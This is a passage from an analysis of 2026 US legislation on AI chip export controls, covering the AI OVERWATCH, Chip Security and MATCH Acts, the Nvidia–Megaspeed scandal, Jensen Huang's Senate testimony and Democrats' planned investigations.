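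It also would not reach everyone who distils models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, The Straits Times reported. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. A factory supplier that trains a small model for one task needs far less computing power than Moonshot does.

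### The three chip bills

The AI OVERWATCH Act, from Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, would stop American companies from selling China chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Trump's administration already forbids those sales but has allowed case-by-case exports of the H200, one generation older. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Banks' office, explains that the version in the Senate's defence bill would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that exports of less advanced chips would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised parties remote access. Later drafts also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. Eastland, writing for Bloomberg on 4 December, reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised text that would make it permanent.

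The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to detect any that go to China. Its House sponsors are Bill Huizenga, who also wrote the House bill on model theft, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. The announcement makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking is infeasible.

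The MATCH Act would make it harder for China to produce its own chips by tightening controls on the machines that make them, which come mainly from a few companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, then impose controls on foreign companies if the talks failed to produce matching rules. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators changed it to require American permission instead. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

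### From the GAIN AI Act to the Nvidia affair

Banks had already tried to restrict chip sales through the defence bill. His GAIN AI Act would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. The Senate passed it in 2025, but the negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. Trump signed the defence bill without it on 18 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025).

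That same month, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. Banks's office claims that the rule for those sales, published in January, adopted the core principles of GAIN AI. If so, the failed bill had some effect on policy, though the rule also allowed sales to Chinese buyers, whom Banks had wanted to put behind American ones. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

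Banks had got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill by 14 July 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports the vote as 219 to 206, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*, which also covers a budget vote that day, reports 216 to 212. The House bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses, but only within the Defense Department.

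On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singaporean data-centre company Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer, and American officials were investigating whether it had diverted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump pressed it to. Beijing calls the spying allegation unfounded, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

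All three chip bills predated the scandal, but their prospects improved quickly after it. Their sponsors cited Nvidia as they renewed their appeals for the bills. On 9 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the White House had added the provisions on overseas data centres to AI OVERWATCH, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Administration officials also gave technical advice on the MATCH Act, though they endorsed none of the bills. A year earlier, the White House had helped Nvidia remove Banks's measure.

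The scandal is a likely reason for that change, because it made Nvidia's assurances about its customers harder to defend. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the election. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, five days after the Times report, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, promised to work for the chip provisions. Opponents who killed the bills in December could now expect stricter ones in January.

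It is also hard to say how much credit Congress deserves for the November rule on data centres. The rule overlaps heavily with AI OVERWATCH and came a week after Mast's announcement, but the White House had written the overlapping provisions for Congress. Eastland reports that the Commerce Department acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Officials were using the bill and the rule to pursue the same policy.

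Lawmakers had more influence on the decision to blacklist Megaspeed. The government had been investigating the company since 2024, and Nvidia had put it on an internal no-sale list in June 2025, but the Commerce Department left it off the Entity List for another 17 months. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts then proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay. The department listed Megaspeed less than four weeks after the Times story. That story started the pressure and Ricketts added to it, but Bessent, as Lutnick's cabinet colleague, may have had more influence than Ricketts.

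### Huang's testimony on 3 December

The Senate Banking Committee called Huang to a hearing on export controls on 3 December. According to lawmakers cited in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), he had by then spent more than 11 hours in a closed interview with House members, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had contradicted parts of his account.

Huang told the senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology and had not found proof that Megaspeed was responsible for the smuggling. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had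 come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone. This is an argument for government help, and it makes the Chip Security Act harder for Nvidia to oppose because the act would provide some.

Huang also wrote that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first. Banks pointed out that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his GAIN AI Act, which was based on the same idea. Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill and did not recall calling it "detrimental" to the United States.

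Committee chair Tim Scott approved adding the chip bills to the defence package shortly before he opened the hearing, so Huang's testimony to the senators could not have influenced him. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The scandal, the House interviews and the publicity around Huang's appearance may all have influenced his decision.

At the hearing, Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the subject (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Ricketts called for subpoenas for Nvidia's directors. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, to be used if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Josh Hawley has not publicly used subpoena power against OpenAI.

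### The case against the chip bills

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues on the conservative opinion site Townhall that Congress is repeating a mistake he once voted for. In 1998, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the defence bill to regulate commercial satellites as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Because the rules were written into law, officials could not change them on their own, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform them.

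Tiahrt fears that customers will turn in the same way to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He would rather concentrate on prohibited buyers and the intermediaries who supply them.

The comparison is useful but incomplete, because foreign companies could already build good satellites in 1998, whereas Triolo says China still struggles to produce enough computing capacity for training. The MATCH Act aims to prolong that shortage by limiting the chipmaking machines China can buy. Huawei's growth is also weak evidence against the controls, since the Chinese government wants companies to use domestic chips regardless of US policy. Concentrating on intermediaries also requires knowing where the chips go, which the Chip Security Act is meant to make possible.

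Tiahrt argues more convincingly that laws are hard to correct. If the ban in AI OVERWATCH lasts 18 months, Congress will have to reconsider it while the technology is still similar. A permanent ban based on today's chip performance could eventually cover ordinary products, and only another act of Congress could remove it.

### Whether the BLADE Act was included

In November, lawmakers circulated language from all four bills. Negotiators had not published the final defence bill when Eastland's report appeared on 4 December, so the fate of the BLADE Act was still unknown. Her sources expected the text as soon as that week. They described three measures on chips, with minimal changes, but her report does not mention BLADE.

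BLADE's absence from the report suggests that the negotiators left it out, though they could have put some of its provisions in another part of a very long bill. Scott is unlikely to have blocked it, because he is one of its sponsors and leads the committee responsible for it. The requirement to sanction every identified copier would be a more obvious problem for an administration that had held back DeepSeek's listing to avoid trouble with Beijing. If the negotiators did leave the bill out, nobody has publicly explained why.

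The negotiators may also have found the chip bills easier to defend. They could point to smuggling, which Nvidia's chief executive would soon acknowledge, while most of the evidence of copying still came from the companies that wanted protection.

Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, and Trump must sign it. He has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, which makes it harder for him to object to the central part of AI OVERWATCH. By early November he had not spoken in favour of any of the three bills.

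### The investigations planned for 2027

When Democrats take control of the Senate in January, Warren would normally replace Scott as chair of the Banking Committee, and her party would have the votes to approve subpoenas. She would also take over an inquiry Scott has begun and records he has told Nvidia to keep.

Schumer has promised investigations of both the Trump administration and Nvidia's leadership. Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election night that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" to print all their subpoenas. Warren, Maria Cantwell, Chris Coons, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Jack Reed of Rhode Island said jointly that Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner" to restore Huang. Cantwell also wants a wider inquiry into how the Commerce Department enforced export controls, according to Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist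 over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*.

Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the other subjects Democrats and outside groups want to pursue. Pursuing it could revive questions about OpenAI's agents that the company has not publicly answered. Distillation is not on their list, perhaps because the companies accused of it are in China, where the Senate cannot in practice enforce a subpoena. It could enforce one against Nvidia, which has already sought out Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers.
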